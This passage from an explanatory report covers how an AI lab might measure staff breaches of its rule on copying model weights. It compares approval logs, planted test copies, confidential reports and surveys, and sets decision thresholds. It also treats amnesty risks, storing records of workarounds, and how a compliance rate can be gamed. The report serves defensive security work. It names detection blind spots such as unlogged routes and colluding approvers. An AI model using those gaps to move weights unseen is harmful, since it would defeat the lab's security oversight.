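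**Interviews.** The auditor can use the approvals register to pick three teams to interview, either those whose requests wait longest for an approver or those that most often request a copy and never make it. In the earlier example, staff requested 20 copies that they never made, and some of those approvals may have come too late. If the lab instead chose the teams with the most violations, everyone in them would know they were under suspicion. The interviewers invite everyone in the three teams and report the obstacles without describing who raised them.

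The lab should treat its first quarter of measurement as a trial. The FAA says that an airline usually needs three to six months between recording its first FOQA data and officially starting the programme, and that checking the data tends to take much longer than people expect. Offices in Germany and some other countries will need to reach an agreement with the works council before measurement begins.

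### Reading the results side by side

The table uses the figures from earlier sections, in which 30 people committed 60 violations. The only new figure is the 27 accounts. The auditor finds fewer than 30 because some people used only a route that the log doesn't cover.

| Source | What it finds | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals compared with copies | 50 copies without approval, from 27 accounts | At least 50 violations, by at least 9% of staff |
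| Alerts and planted copies | 30 real copies flagged, and 20 of 40 planted ones | About 60 violations (45 to 88) |
| Alerts and confidential reports | 30 copies flagged, 16 reported, 8 in both | About 60 violations (44 to 96) |
| Outside survey | 9 admissions in 180 replies | 5% of those who replied, and 3% to 43% of all staff |
| Interviews | Causes and routes | No rate |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. The 50 is a minimum, because a gatekeeper has confirmed each copy. The two estimates of 60 agree partly because both start from the same 30 alerts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The lab's best summary is that staff broke the rule at least 50 times and probably about 60, and that at least 27 staff were involved, unless some of the accounts belonged to the same person.

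The gap between the 30 copies the alert flagged and the 50 the auditor found is the easiest to explain. The log recorded the other 20, so the lab already has the data and needs a better alert.

The difference between 50 and 60 suggests that some copies never reached the log, but it could be chance, since both ranges include 50. Individual reports are more convincing because each report of an unlogged copy points to a specific hole in the logging. If the log misses ten of the 60 copies and staff are equally likely to report any copy, two or three of the 16 reports should describe unlogged copies.

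The auditor's count can also show that a test was bad. Suppose the alert had caught 36 of the 40 planted copies, a detection rate of 90%. Dividing 30 by 0.9 gives about 33 violations, but the gatekeepers have already confirmed 50. The testers must have planted copies of the kind the alert was written to catch.

The survey's 5% is lower than the 9% in the log. Some of the people behind those 27 accounts lied, forgot, misread the question or didn't reply. The lab can't tell which, but a gap that grows each quarter would suggest that staff trust the programme less. If the survey gave 15% instead, there might be a widely used route that the log doesn't cover, or people might be ticking boxes at random. A high figure for the server that never existed would suggest random ticking.

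If even one interviewee describes moving weights through a backup system that nobody had thought to log, the lab should treat every total in the table as too low until it has checked.

### Deciding what to do

The lab should write its decision rules before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who likes the approval system will find reasons to blame the staff, and a researcher who hates it will find reasons to abolish it. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and a lab with better data should adjust them.

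| What the lab finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| One copy that nobody can locate, that went to an outsider, or that the account holder denies making | Opens an investigation the same day |
| The alert flags fewer than 80% of the copies in the auditor's count | Fixes the alert |
| One obstacle accounts for a third or more of the workarounds | Fixes the tool or step that causes it |
| Two quarters after the fix, more than 5% of the people who copy weights still break the rule | Changes the rule |
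| One copy by a route with no logging | Adds a control on that route |

One suspicious copy is enough to open an investigation, because nobody can recover stolen weights. Opening an investigation doesn't mean the lab has withdrawn its promise not to punish employees who disclose what they did. An employee who put weights on her own laptop to work on a train, and said so, should expect the lab to examine the laptop thoroughly but not to punish her.

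Suppose the gatekeepers learn that 24 of the 50 copies happened because no approver was awake, 15 because a debugging tool wouldn't run inside the research environment, and 11 for various other reasons. The alert needs fixing because it flagged only 30 of the 50 copies. The lab also needs a rota of approvers for nights and weekends, since their absence accounts for almost half of the copies. The debugging tool problem accounts for 30%, just below the threshold, but a sensible manager would probably fix it anyway.

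The lab can leave the rule unchanged at this point. If people keep breaking it when approvers are available and the tools work, they probably can't follow it and still do their work. The lab might then approve certain machines in advance, so that routine copies to them don't need a second person. This change will lower the violation count even if people make just as many copies, so the lab should also track how many copies exist outside the research environment, which is the risk the rule was meant to limit.

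Adding a control is the right response when the lab can't see a route. The lab can start logging the route immediately and block it once the approved route works. If it blocks the backup system earlier, while no approver is available at night, staff who depend on that system will look for another route that the lab doesn't know about.

The lab will also want to know whether a fix worked. A fall from 50 confirmed copies to 40 could easily be chance, but a fall to about 30 would be unlikely to happen by chance. Even then, staff may be behaving better only because they know the lab is counting copies.

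### Does an amnesty shelter thieves?

A security chief might worry that a thief could copy a model, report the copying as a workaround and be protected by the lab's promise. The El Paso case shows that a committee can accept something it shouldn't, especially if a member is close to the people involved.

The promise protects staff only from discipline, and only for copies made for work, so it does not protect a thief from prosecution. Reporting also brings the security team to the machine where the copy is, which a thief would want to avoid. If a report turns out to be a lie, the lab can use all of it as evidence, as with ASAP's exclusions for crime and falsification. Staff should know this from the start.

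A thief might still report one copy and hide another, so the lab should check where the file went in every case, even if the person's story is as believable as the former Google engineer's.

Under the programme, investigators may wait several hours for a name they could otherwise have looked up at once, but they should have fewer copies to investigate. If the rota and a working debugging tool removed most of the lab's 60 violations, a thief's copy would be one of perhaps 20 instead of one of 60.

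### Does a record of workarounds help attackers?

This objection is harder to answer. A file listing every unlogged route out of the research environment would be almost as useful to a hostile state as an insider would be. An outside body is probably easier to hack than the lab itself, and its staff may be easier to bribe.

The lab can limit the file to the date, hour and model of each reported copy, which is all the outside body needs for matching. Staff can describe the route on a separate form with no name or date, which goes to a few engineers at the lab on a computer with no network connection. Once the engineers have closed the route, they delete the description and keep a note of the cause. ASAP requires airlines to keep records for at least two years so that committees can check whether fixes lasted, but a lab could keep a test for the route instead of a description of it. Anyone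 else who wants the data should first have to accept the same limits. An FAA order (2023) requires any other government agency that wants ASAP reports to do so in writing.

These methods don't help if the lab collects descriptions of workarounds faster than it fixes them. An airline that receives 310 reports and makes three improvements has wasted an opportunity, but a lab that did the same would be storing a list of ways to get around its weight-access rule that still work. A lab without engineers to spare should ask about one or two systems at a time.

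### Does a published rate become a target?

If the head of research has promised the board a compliance rate of 99%, staff will find ways to reach that number. Approvers might grant every request within seconds, managers might issue a written exception to anyone who asks, and team leaders might hint that reporting violations makes the team look bad. These practices would raise the measured rate without making the weights safer.

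A manager could also reach the target by changing the denominator. The invented lab's compliance rate is 97% if the denominator includes only copies that left the research environment, but 99.7% if it includes all sessions.

A lab can make the rate harder to game by never linking pay or promotion to the count, and by letting the outside body choose the denominator and publish the figure. The figure should appear with its range and the share of machines that send logs. The outside body can also report how many exceptions are open and what share of approvals came within ten seconds, since gaming would raise both. Staff might adapt to these measures too, so the lab should probably publish a list of what it fixed more prominently than any rate.

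When a reporting programme is new, a rise in confidential reports usually means that staff have begun to trust it. A board that expects the number to fall will read the rise as bad news, and someone may be tempted to discourage reporting.

### What the programme can't detect

The programme can't detect a copy that leaves no log entry and nobody mentions, and the statistician can't estimate how many such copies there are.

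Matching transfers to approvals also can't detect two people who agree to break the spirit of the rule. If a colleague approves a copy that she knows has no legitimate purpose, the approval matches the transfer and the session counts as compliant. Sessions with the careless approvals described earlier also count as compliant.

The count also leaves out people such as a cloud provider's engineers, whose access was at issue in the dispute over Anthropic's policy. These engineers have no gatekeeper, receive no survey and may not appear in the lab's logs.

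Finally, the programme works poorly when violations are rare, because it needs dozens a quarter to produce a useful estimate. If staff at a lab broke the rule only twice, the alert, the reports and the survey might all miss both copies, and the results would look the same as those of a lab where everyone complied.
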